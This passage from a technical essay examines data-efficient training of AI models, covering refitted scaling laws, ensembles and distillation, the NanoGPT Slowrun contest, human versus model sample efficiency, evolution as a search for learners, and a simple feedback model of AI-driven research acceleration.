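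The earlier worked example, with 1 billion weights and 22.7 billion tokens, shows the effect of a finite increase in model size. Under the refitted law, every row of the table has the same loss.

| Weights | Tokens needed | Data multiplier | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22.7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2 billion | 13.0 billion | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| 10 billion | 6.5 billion | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 billion | 4.3 billion | 5.3 | 19 |
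| 1 trillion | 3.6 billion | 6.3 | 160 |
| No limit | 3.2 billion | 7.1 | No limit |

The first doubling of model size cuts the text needed by 43% and raises training compute by only 15%, although the larger model also takes twice the compute to run. The last tenfold increase in the table takes more than eight times the training compute and cuts the text needed by only another 15%.

The formula assumes that the model reads each text once and that the law still holds for networks thousands of times larger than their data would normally justify, which is far beyond the runs used to fit it. It also assumes a compute-optimal baseline, but developers often train small models on around 2,000 tokens per weight because small models take less compute to run. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives a limit of about 160, so a large data multiplier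 over such a model may only reflect a larger network.

A search that lets the network grow can therefore report a multiplier of 3 or 4 without having found any new inductive bias.

### Many passes over 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested what happens when text is limited but compute is not, using ordinary Transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights and 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, extra passes over the text lower the loss at first and then raise it, because the network starts memorising the text. Extra weights stop helping for much the same reason, and a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

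Much stronger weight decay fixes this. The usual value is 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for the smallest network and 3.2 for the two largest. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as networks grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary model. The data multiplier of 2.29 mentioned earlier comes from this limit. The largest network trained had a multiplier of 2.09, so making a single network even larger would gain little.

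The multipliers of 2.29 and 7.1 are measured from different baselines. The baseline for the lower figure is a network with 600 million weights, trained for several passes over 200 million tokens. It has three weights per token, about 60 times the compute-optimal ratio, so it already had most of the data saving that comes from a larger network.

Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged, can reduce loss further. Suppose one network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in another, and a second network does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.20. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 in both places, for a loss of 0.69. If both networks made the same mistakes, averaging wouldn't reduce the loss.

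An ensemble that averages three networks with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Large ensembles work best when their members are slightly overfitted, with about twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay that would be best for a network used alone, perhaps because overfitting makes the members differ more. An ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion weights each had a measured data multiplier of 3.75. The 5.17 reported earlier is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large networks, so the measured figure is safer to quote.

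Running eight networks for every prediction takes eight times the compute of running one. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate others, avoids most of the extra compute. The ensemble generates text, and a new network trains on a mixture of that text and the original. The multipliers marked "about" in the table are rough conversions of the losses, using the paper's fitted curves.

| Learner | Loss | Data multiplier |
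|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 3.75 | 1 |
| One network, 300 million weights, strong weight decay | 3.57 | about 1.6 |
| The same, taught by a network of its own size | 3.43 | about 2.3 |
| The same, taught by an ensemble of eight | 3.36 | about 2.8 |
| The ensemble of eight | 3.32 | about 3.1 |
| Limit for ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Surprisingly, a network can learn from another of the same size that saw the same text. One theory is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself, so it acts like a small ensemble. Keeping the original text in the mixture matters because other researchers have found that models trained only on model-written text can get worse.

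The ensemble limit's multiplier stayed above 5 at all four amounts of text tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens. The largest language models train on thousands of times more text.

The paper's most striking result, a 17.5-fold data saving when an existing model continues training on mathematical text, has a weaker baseline. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. But smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run did not get that improvement.

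### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs (2026), a research group, runs a public contest called the NanoGPT Slowrun. Unlike the NanoGPT speedrun, which rewards fast training, it gives contestants 100 million tokens of web text and almost unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The organisers convert a loss into a data multiplier by working out how many tokens Nanochat, an open-source training program, would need to reach the same loss.

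The first entry, in February 2026, was a single Transformer with 2.7 billion weights and a weight decay of 1.6. By mid-March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported tenfold data efficiency from an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported 12.9-fold data efficiency.

The method gets many networks from a few training runs. The learning rate starts high, falls over two passes through the text, then jumps back up. At each low point the program saves a copy of the network, and the next jump pushes the network towards a different solution. From the ninth cycle on, each copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before. The program then uses a small piece of unused text to set how much each copy's predictions count. The method matched eight separately trained networks after 56 passes instead of 256. The record of 12.9 took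 960 passes, but 256 passes already gave 12.0.

Applying the Nanochat curve to the losses in the contest's log gives a rough breakdown of the progress:

| Change | Loss afterwards | Data multiplier | Factor gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, many passes, strong regularisation | 3.402 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average of eight networks | 3.264 | 5.2 | 1.35 |
| Four changes to the architecture | 3.185 | 6.4 | 1.22 |
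| Longer training, and each network learning from the last | 3.126 | 8.0 | 1.25 |
| Looped layers, more networks, tuning and other changes | 3.001 | 12.1 | 1.51 |
| *q0* | 2.987 | 12.9 | 1.06 |

The four architectural changes include SwiGLU and skip connections between early and late layers. The fifth row mixes architecture with everything else, so architecture could account for a factor of between 1.22 and 1.85 of the 12.9. A separate track, limited to an hour of training, helps narrow this range because its records are single networks and mostly add one change at a time. Those records rose from 3.9 to 6.1, with architectural changes contributing a factor of about 1.3 and changes such as reshuffling the text and averaging weights contributing 1.2. Most of the 12.9 therefore comes from size, repetition, regularisation and ensembling.

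The Nanochat curve is also a weak baseline at this scale. Its loss on 100 million tokens is 4.73, while the network used in *q0* reached 3.80 in one ordinary pass and 3.37 in four. These losses already count as multipliers of 2.3 and 4.0. Much of the difference between Slowrun's 12.9 and the 5.17 of *Pre-training under infinite compute* probably comes from the baseline, since the latter paper's baseline used tuned passes. Mandal and colleagues also report 16-fold efficiency on three question-answering tests, but given their stated sampling error, the figure could be anywhere from about 13 to 18.

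The record run processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match what Nanochat would learn from 1.29 billion. Even if both networks used the same number of operations per token, that would be about 75 times the compute.

Q Labs has since tried to predict how far this can go. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extend the scaling law to *U* distinct tokens, *R* passes and *M* networks:

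$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{(UR)^{b}} + L_{\text{overfit}} - L_{\text{ensemble}}$$

The damage from overfitting is proportional to a power of *R* − 1 and grows with the network's size relative to its text. The benefit of an ensemble is proportional to a power of 1 − 1/*M*, so it levels off as networks are added. With one pass (*R* = 1) and one network (*M* = 1), both terms are zero and the ordinary law remains. For 5 trillion distinct tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion weights. With a budget of 10²⁹ operations, the new law gives nearly 7,000 times as many, spread over an ensemble. The idea is partly inspired by the human brain, which has far more connections per word heard than language models have weights per token. But Vegesna and colleagues tested their settings only up to 16 times the compute used to fit the law, so the figure of 7,000 extrapolates far beyond their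 tests.

### Writing new text from old

Ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, although many documents are related, such as a paper and the code that implements it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, use these relations to produce more training text without a stronger model or any outside data. They pretrain a model as usual, find pairs of similar documents in its training text, and train the model to write one document of each pair when given the other. The model then writes new documents based on the originals. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. They then train a fresh model on the original and new documents together.

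They tested this on models with 3 billion weights. In the smaller experiment, every model processed 200 billion tokens. The baseline read 10 billion distinct tokens 20 times and answered 47.7% of questions correctly across six tests. A model trained on 200 billion distinct tokens scored 5.5 percentage points higher. The model with synthetic text read 75 billion synthetic tokens once and the 10 billion real ones 12.5 times. It scored 2.3 points above the baseline, which is 42% of the gain from having 200 billion distinct tokens. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion distinct tokens and a trillion processed, the model with synthetic text achieved 48% of the gain from having 482 billion distinct tokens.

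These percentages are shares of the accuracy gain, not data multipliers. Earlier research found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, so 50 billion distinct tokens would probably have done nearly as well as 200 billion in the smaller experiment. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling of distinct text up to 50 billion tokens, 42% of the gain corresponds to a data multiplier of about 2.

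The comparison also doesn't equalize total compute, because Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final training run, which leaves out the compute for the first model and for writing the synthetic text. The first model alone could nearly double the total. Automatic checks found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger, compared with 2% of real ones, so the method may work better for general language skills than for facts.

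### When the trade is worth making

Some methods save both data and compute. Pretraining on cellular automata saved both by a factor of 1.6, and Primer's changes to the Transformer reduced both the tokens processed and the compute. Strong weight decay adds no compute, but it helps mainly in large networks trained for many passes over the data. In *q0*, saving four copies of a network near the end of a four-pass run and averaging their predictions helped about as much as 11% more data. This required no extra training, but running the result takes four times as much compute.

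Choosing better text also saves tokens and compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better datasets cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. However, filtering discards text, so it may use more of the raw supply per token kept.

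Larger networks, repeated passes, ensembles and synthetic text all use more compute to reduce the data needed. Slowrun's first entry took 47 minutes on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $12. At that rate, the April record, which used 32 GPUs for 68 hours, cost roughly $4,200. It matched Nanochat trained on 1.1 billion more tokens, so the compute cost just under $4 for each million tokens it replaced. Web text costs less than that until it runs out, but paying people to write new text would cost far more. At 5 cents a word, a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost $37,500.

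Saving a token of data takes more compute with a larger network, because each pass takes more operations, and for the largest models the total is prohibitive. Matching a frontier run of 10²⁶ operations with a thirteenth of its text would take at least 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations at Slowrun's ratio. The first steps, such as using a network twice the compute-optimal size or making four passes instead of one, take much less compute.

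The case for using extra compute to save data is strongest in science, where one data point may require a laboratory experiment or hours on a supercomputer. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied a single recipe for training on repeated data to three such fields. The resulting models matched baselines trained on up to 56 times as much distinct data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. As with Slowrun, these multipliers depend on how well the baselines used their own data.

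A better architecture can add to these savings. Four architectural changes lowered the loss of a single Slowrun network by 0.081 and the loss of an eight-network ensemble by 0.079, so averaging the networks had evidently not already provided the same benefit. If that holds more generally, a searched architecture that needs half the data would still help a developer who already uses large ensembles and many passes.

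## Evolution as a search for efficient learners

People learn to talk, drive and write programs from much less data than AI models train on. Some researchers therefore treat the brain as proof that a far more efficient learner exists, and evolution as proof that a search can find one. In the terms of architecture search, each lifetime is an inner loop and natural selection is the outer loop. The argument has four steps:

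1. People need far less data than models to reach similar abilities.
2. The difference comes from something evolution found.
3. The genome is small, so whatever evolution found has a short description.
4. An automated search can find a design that has a short description.

### Words and tokens

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is true of a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

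Neither ratio is a data multiplier, because a data multiplier compares learners at equal performance. Language models know far more facts than any person. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. Measured in bits per byte, people never reach the model's level, so their data multiplier is undefined. It is also unclear how few tokens a model would need to learn only what one adult knows.

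Patel's comparison of new skills partly avoids this problem. A student practises a textbook problem once or twice, while a pretrained model may still need examples from hundreds of human experts to learn a new office skill, plus hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. But Samuel Knoche (2026) points out in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in the prompt. How efficient a model looks therefore depends on how close the new skill is to what it already knows.

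Driving raises the same issue. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if we count the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. By Knoche's figures, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves and Tesla's about 10 billion under supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is 7 million and 330 million hours, or roughly 70 and 3,600 times the 93,000 or so waking hours in 16 years. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless we also count Waymo's billions of simulated miles.

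Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Knoche that the gap remains even with equal data. He argued that no known algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

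### Sensory data and brain size

Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison, partly because children learn from much more than words. The retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Allowing for what the second eye adds, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes. At about 4 bits per token, a text collection of 40 trillion tokens holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model.

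Patel estimates that a person receives only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, including sensory input. Knoche's figure, at 4 bits per token, comes to 600 trillion. The estimates differ so much because most of what we see is repetitive, and how much of it to count as new data is a matter of judgement. Someone looking at a computer screen, for example, receives nearly the same picture every second.

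Blind people are a counterexample to the idea that sensory data explain human efficiency. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. People born blind would then get less than a hundredth as much data as sighted people, yet they are as intelligent, apart from tasks that require sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are no less intelligent.

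The strength of the counterexample depends on how much of a person's sensory data comes from vision. Knoche guesses that the other senses together might supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind child loses only half the total. Deafblind people are harder to explain this way, because they lack hearing too. Their abilities suggest that people need some sensory input to learn well, but not hundreds of terabytes.

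Knoche's other explanation is the brain's size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos. Larger networks need less data, but under the scaling law even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 7 to 23 compared with a compute-optimal model. Size therefore cannot explain a ratio of 50,000 unless brains follow a different law. Size may matter more for cars, whose computers hold much smaller networks. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each.

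### Games with the clues removed

Another possibility is that people learn new tasks quickly because they already know so much. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a simple game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but they didn't know the goal. The researchers changed the graphics, and in one case the way ladders work, but kept the layout. A different group of 120 people played each version.

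| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
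| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the clues made people 11 times slower, and their movements became almost random. The true slowdown may be larger, because many players gave up on this version and the time limit was 30 minutes.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with altered ones. The agent needed about 4 million either way, which is about 1,300 times as many as people with normal graphics and 600 times as many with altered ones. The agent could not solve the larger game, so the ratio with all clues hidden is unknown. If hiding them made people 11 times slower on the smaller game too, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the agent would still need about 120 times as many.

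That remainder may be due to other prior knowledge rather than a better learning algorithm. Even without visual clues, players knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character, and that games have goals. A commenter on Knoche's essay cites a system that had built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people.

Agents have also improved since 2018. EfficientZero V2 starts from random weights, learns a model of the game, and uses it to plan. According to Knoche, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. It did very badly on games that require long exploration for rare rewards. On Private Eye, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects that such agents gain much of their skill from replayed or imagined play, while a person replaying a memory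 is not taking in anything new. The objection is fair when comparing agents with brains, but it does not change the number of environment steps the agent needed.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, the screen showed a robot and a princess, and further rewards were hidden in empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

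### What evolution found

Evolution can account only for knowledge that people inherit. Infants can tell objects from their background at about two months, but take 18 to 24 months to recognise individual objects quickly and accurately. Dubey and colleagues note that the earlier an ability appears, the more its absence slowed players down. This pattern is consistent with both inherited knowledge and fast early learning.

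In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that animals learn quickly mainly because of inherited wiring. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, too soon for any learning algorithm to have produced these skills. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Inherited wiring can also make learning faster. Rats, for example, inherit the tendency to form mental maps but learn the map of each place.

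Zador's best examples are behaviours that an animal needs soon after birth. But Zador also notes that people may spend more time learning than any other animal, and nobody inherits the ability to drive or program. Inherited wiring could still help by making certain patterns easier to learn, as convolution does.

Evolution may instead have found good reward functions, the inborn signals that lead the brain to seek some things and avoid others. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued for this in an interview with Patel. Knoche considers curiosity the best-supported example. Agent57, which earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including some where standard agents almost never find a reward. The benchmark measures final scores, so Agent57's result is not direct evidence of sample efficiency.

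The third candidate is the brain's learning rule, which remains unknown. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that every biologically plausible rule proposed so far has at best roughly matched backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. This is evidence against those proposals, but the brain may use a rule nobody has thought of. The essay also argues that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, without major new mutations. If so, whatever makes brains efficient is probably much older than humans.

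*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Good teaching and books therefore explain part of why people learn so quickly. But language models read many of the same books, so culture does not obviously explain why the models need more data than people do.

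### An experiment with evolved starting weights

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated how evolution might prepare a brain to learn. They briefly trained each network in a population, then scored it. The best three became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured starting weights from which a network learns well. Biologists call this effect of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

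In one task, networks learned facts about items, such as that a canary can fly. Without evolution, a network needed 1,597 epochs to reach the target. After 4,000 generations, an evolved network needed 148, although evolved networks did no better than random ones before training. In a pole-balancing task, evolved networks also performed no better than untrained ones, but they agreed with successful networks on whether to push left or right more often than chance.

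The 11-fold saving is in passes over the same data. Midler and Vazquez did not test whether the evolved network could learn from fewer facts, and evolution used the same facts as the final test. The search trained 100 networks per generation for 100 epochs each, or about 40 million epochs in total. The evolved network saves 1,449 epochs each time it is trained, so it would take nearly 28,000 training runs to offset the search.

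eLife published the paper with its reviews in August 2026, and the editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that are repeatedly trained for a short time and randomly changed, but without selection. Until somebody runs that test, it is unclear how much selection contributed. The reviewer also found it implausible that animals inherit a complete set of weights, and suggested evolving networks on many tasks instead of one. The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery. It closely resembles MAML, with evolution in place of the outer gradient step, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had already simulated learning that guides evolution in 1987.

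### 750 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}.$$

A model with 5 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the 750 megabytes in the human genome. Patel concludes that evolution cannot have done the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome has no room for the weights. Only 1% to 2% of the genome, about 7 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. Other parts control when and where genes are active, so the description of the brain could be larger than that, but the 750 megabytes must also describe the rest of the body.

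Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain's wiring. With 10¹¹ neurons, it takes about 37 bits to identify a connection's target neuron. Listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its list would fit in about 7 kilobytes.

A large brain therefore has to grow from rules. The single rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, for example, can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression of the brain's wiring into the genome the genomic bottleneck, and suggests that it helps learning. A small genome cannot store a separate solution for every situation, so evolution has to favour rules that work in many. The visual and auditory cortices, for instance, have similar wiring although they process very different data. *Encoding innate ability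 through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a simple genome can produce a complex circuit that works with little learning.

The genome's limited capacity is good evidence that evolution did not supply a trained model, but much weaker evidence that the useful part is simple. Even 10 megabytes is a lot of code for a learning algorithm, since Knoche thinks a few hundred lines might be enough to train a general AI. The genome also relies on cells that already have the machinery to read it, just as a short program relies on the libraries it calls. A short description can still be very hard to find, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) different descriptions of just 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text.

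### How much a search learns by selecting

Suppose a search tests *M* independent proposals and keeps the best. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that any one proposal is the design *x*, and *Q′*(*x*) the probability that the search ends up with *x*. The search can only return *x* if one of the *M* proposals was *x*, and the chance of that is at most *M* times *Q*(*x*). So

$$Q'(x) \le M\,Q(x), \qquad \log_2 \frac{Q'(x)}{Q(x)} \le \log_2 M.$$

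Choosing the best of *M* candidates adds at most log₂ *M* bits to the information already built into the process that proposed them. The best of 100 adds at most 6.6 bits, and the best of a million adds at most 20. Searches that build on earlier results can add further bits in each round. Karpathy's autoresearch either keeps or undoes each edit, which yields at most one bit per experiment, so 100 experiments yield at most 100 bits, about as much information as 12 characters of text.

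Any information about the design that selection doesn't supply has to come from the proposer. About one in 10⁷ random programs solved AutoML-Zero's simplest task, so finding one takes about 23 bits of selection. If a language model needs only 100 tries, selection supplies 6.6 bits and the model's training supplies the other 17. A short search may therefore be unable to find a learner that no existing idea suggests, even if that learner is compact.

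The limit applies only to information from selection. An agent can also read error messages and loss curves, which contain much more information than a keep-or-undo decision. The outer loop in the search for DiscoRL had a gradient for every weight in the learning rule. Evolution worked without gradients, but by Zador's account it had quadrillions of individuals and hundreds of millions of years.

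### Will people design the algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) accepts that better learners than today's exist but expects people to design them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a learning program, and learning within a lifetime to a training run. On this view, engineers write the code in place of evolution, much as they designed aeroplanes by studying birds and aerodynamics rather than by evolutionary search.

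Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a long time to run and rest on a few general principles. If it takes weeks or months to find out how good a learner is, the outer loop gets only dozens of bits of information, which is enough to tune a design but not to invent one. Byrnes also expects a learner found by blind search to run far more slowly than one written by a person. A network that needs a memory might have to imitate one with matrix multiplications, while a programmer would use the computer's memory.

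One commenter replied that people had already used search to find new learning algorithms, citing AutoML-Zero and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Byrnes answered that the 2021 search had produced only a loss function, which contained at most 104 bits of information. People had written the thousands of lines of code around it and deliberately made the search space broad enough to include existing methods.

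Another commenter pointed to GPT-3, which can learn from examples in its prompt although nobody designed a procedure for that. Byrnes considers this learning too limited, because the model cannot keep building new ideas on earlier ones without changing its weights. The commenter suggested that a model could store new knowledge in an external memory instead. A third commenter estimated that a network designed to suit its hardware would run much less than ten times slower than specialised code. They also thought full automation was possible but would take a very large amount of computation, something like 10³³ operations, which is ten million times as many as a frontier training run uses.

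Byrnes wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no learning algorithm designed from scratch by meta-learning had produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since matched or beaten the best hand-designed rules on several benchmarks. This weakens his point but does not refute his larger claim, because people designed the agents and the form of the rule, and gradients supplied far more information than selection could.

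Language-model agents search automatically, but they work much as Byrnes says engineers do, by reading earlier work, forming hypotheses and testing them. They also keep their code and notes from one experiment to the next, whereas evolution keeps almost nothing that an animal learns during its life. Byrnes's case against blind search therefore does not rule out that agents will design better learners. Whether they can depends on how well they invent ideas that are not in their training data. The optimizer runs at Prime Intellect are a poor sign, because agents there made no progress once every idea had to be new.

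## What more efficient learners imply for the pace of AI progress

A language model that finds a more efficient learner may speed up the development of its own successor, which may then search better still. Whether AI progress would accelerate as a result depends on five premises:

1. Searches keep finding savings.
2. The savings multiply when developers combine them.
3. The savings hold at frontier scale.
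4. Data or compute is what limits progress.
5. Better models make the next search faster.

Recent searches keep finding savings, such as the Arena's 2.6-fold cut in training tokens. But agents rely mostly on published ideas, and in Epoch AI's test they could not match a method they had not read about. Easy savings may therefore run out, though that could take years because nobody has tried most published ideas in combination and people keep publishing new ones.

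Savings from separate improvements often don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues combined four Transformer improvements and gained much less than the product of their separate gains, perhaps because the improvements fixed some of the same problems. Savings from different sources can overlap less. In the Slowrun, for example, architectural changes helped an ensemble of eight networks almost as much as they helped a single network.

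Many savings also shrink or disappear in longer runs, as the Arena's did within an hour. Developers can identify and discard these by testing at several sizes, and a few savings grow with scale, such as the Transformer's over the LSTM. The argument holds as long as some savings persist, but the average saving from small runs overstates what a frontier developer would gain.

More efficient pretraining matters little if something else limits a model's capabilities. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference in scores came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. That stage also uses a lot of data and compute, so a learner that needed fewer attempts at each practice task would need less compute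 there.

Better models clearly speed up parts of a search. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But the experiments still have to run, so research doesn't necessarily go eight times as fast. Most of the dispute about acceleration is over whether the time needed to run experiments limits research in this way.

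### Savings converted to months

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a one-off saving by a factor of *k* is worth

$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues estimate *g* in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI lists their main result as sixfold a year, with confidence intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models.

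| Yearly improvement | Value of a 2.6-fold gain | Value of a 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 6 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, a gain like the Arena's would equal about six months of progress if it held at frontier scale. That is a useful lead for one company, but it would hardly change when the whole field reaches a given capability.

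A faster rate of discovery eventually matters more than any single gain. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer who finds a tenfold gain today moves 15 months ahead of that trend and stays 15 months ahead. If discovery becomes twice as fast instead, efficiency grows 36-fold a year. This gives no immediate advantage, but it overtakes the tenfold gain after 15 months. After three years, efficiency has grown 46,656-fold, compared with 2,160-fold from the old trend and the tenfold gain combined.

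### A feedback loop with diminishing returns

Savings usually get harder to find as research goes on. A simple model of this uses the total research effort so far, *E*, and the efficiency of the best learner, *A*. Suppose that doubling *E* multiplies *A* by 2ʳ. A low *r* means that returns diminish quickly. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that a learner twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. Then

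$$A = E^{r}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = cA,$$

where *c* is a constant that sets the initial speed.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r* − 1). Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1, which makes this factor less than 1.

With *r* = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.59 times as much effort as the last but 21% less time. With *r* = 0.75, each doubling takes 2.52 times as much effort and 26% more time. Both cases in the table start at the sixfold yearly rate, at which efficiency doubles in 4.6 months.

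| Doubling of efficiency | Months with *r* = 0.75 | Months with *r* = 1 | Months with *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 9.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Seventh | 18.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Tenth | 37.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 162 | 46 | 20 |

So a thousandfold gain takes 20 months in one case and more than 13 years in the other. With *r* = 1.5, the model predicts infinite efficiency after 22.5 months. No real learner can become infinitely efficient, so the acceleration would have to end before then, and the model does not show when.

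Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because better software drives it without extra hardware. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains that researchers often estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI reports that published estimates lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. These estimates are based on a threefold improvement in efficiency each year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which would roughly double *r* (ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1). But a faster historical rate implies a higher true *r* only if research produced the gains, and some of them may have come from larger training runs.

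### Compute for experiments

The feedback model assumes that AI can supply everything research needs. In practice, somebody has to test each idea on chips, and a large increase in AI researchers could leave most of them waiting for a turn. The outcome depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists describe with formulas such as

$$R = \left(\frac{L^{\rho} + C^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

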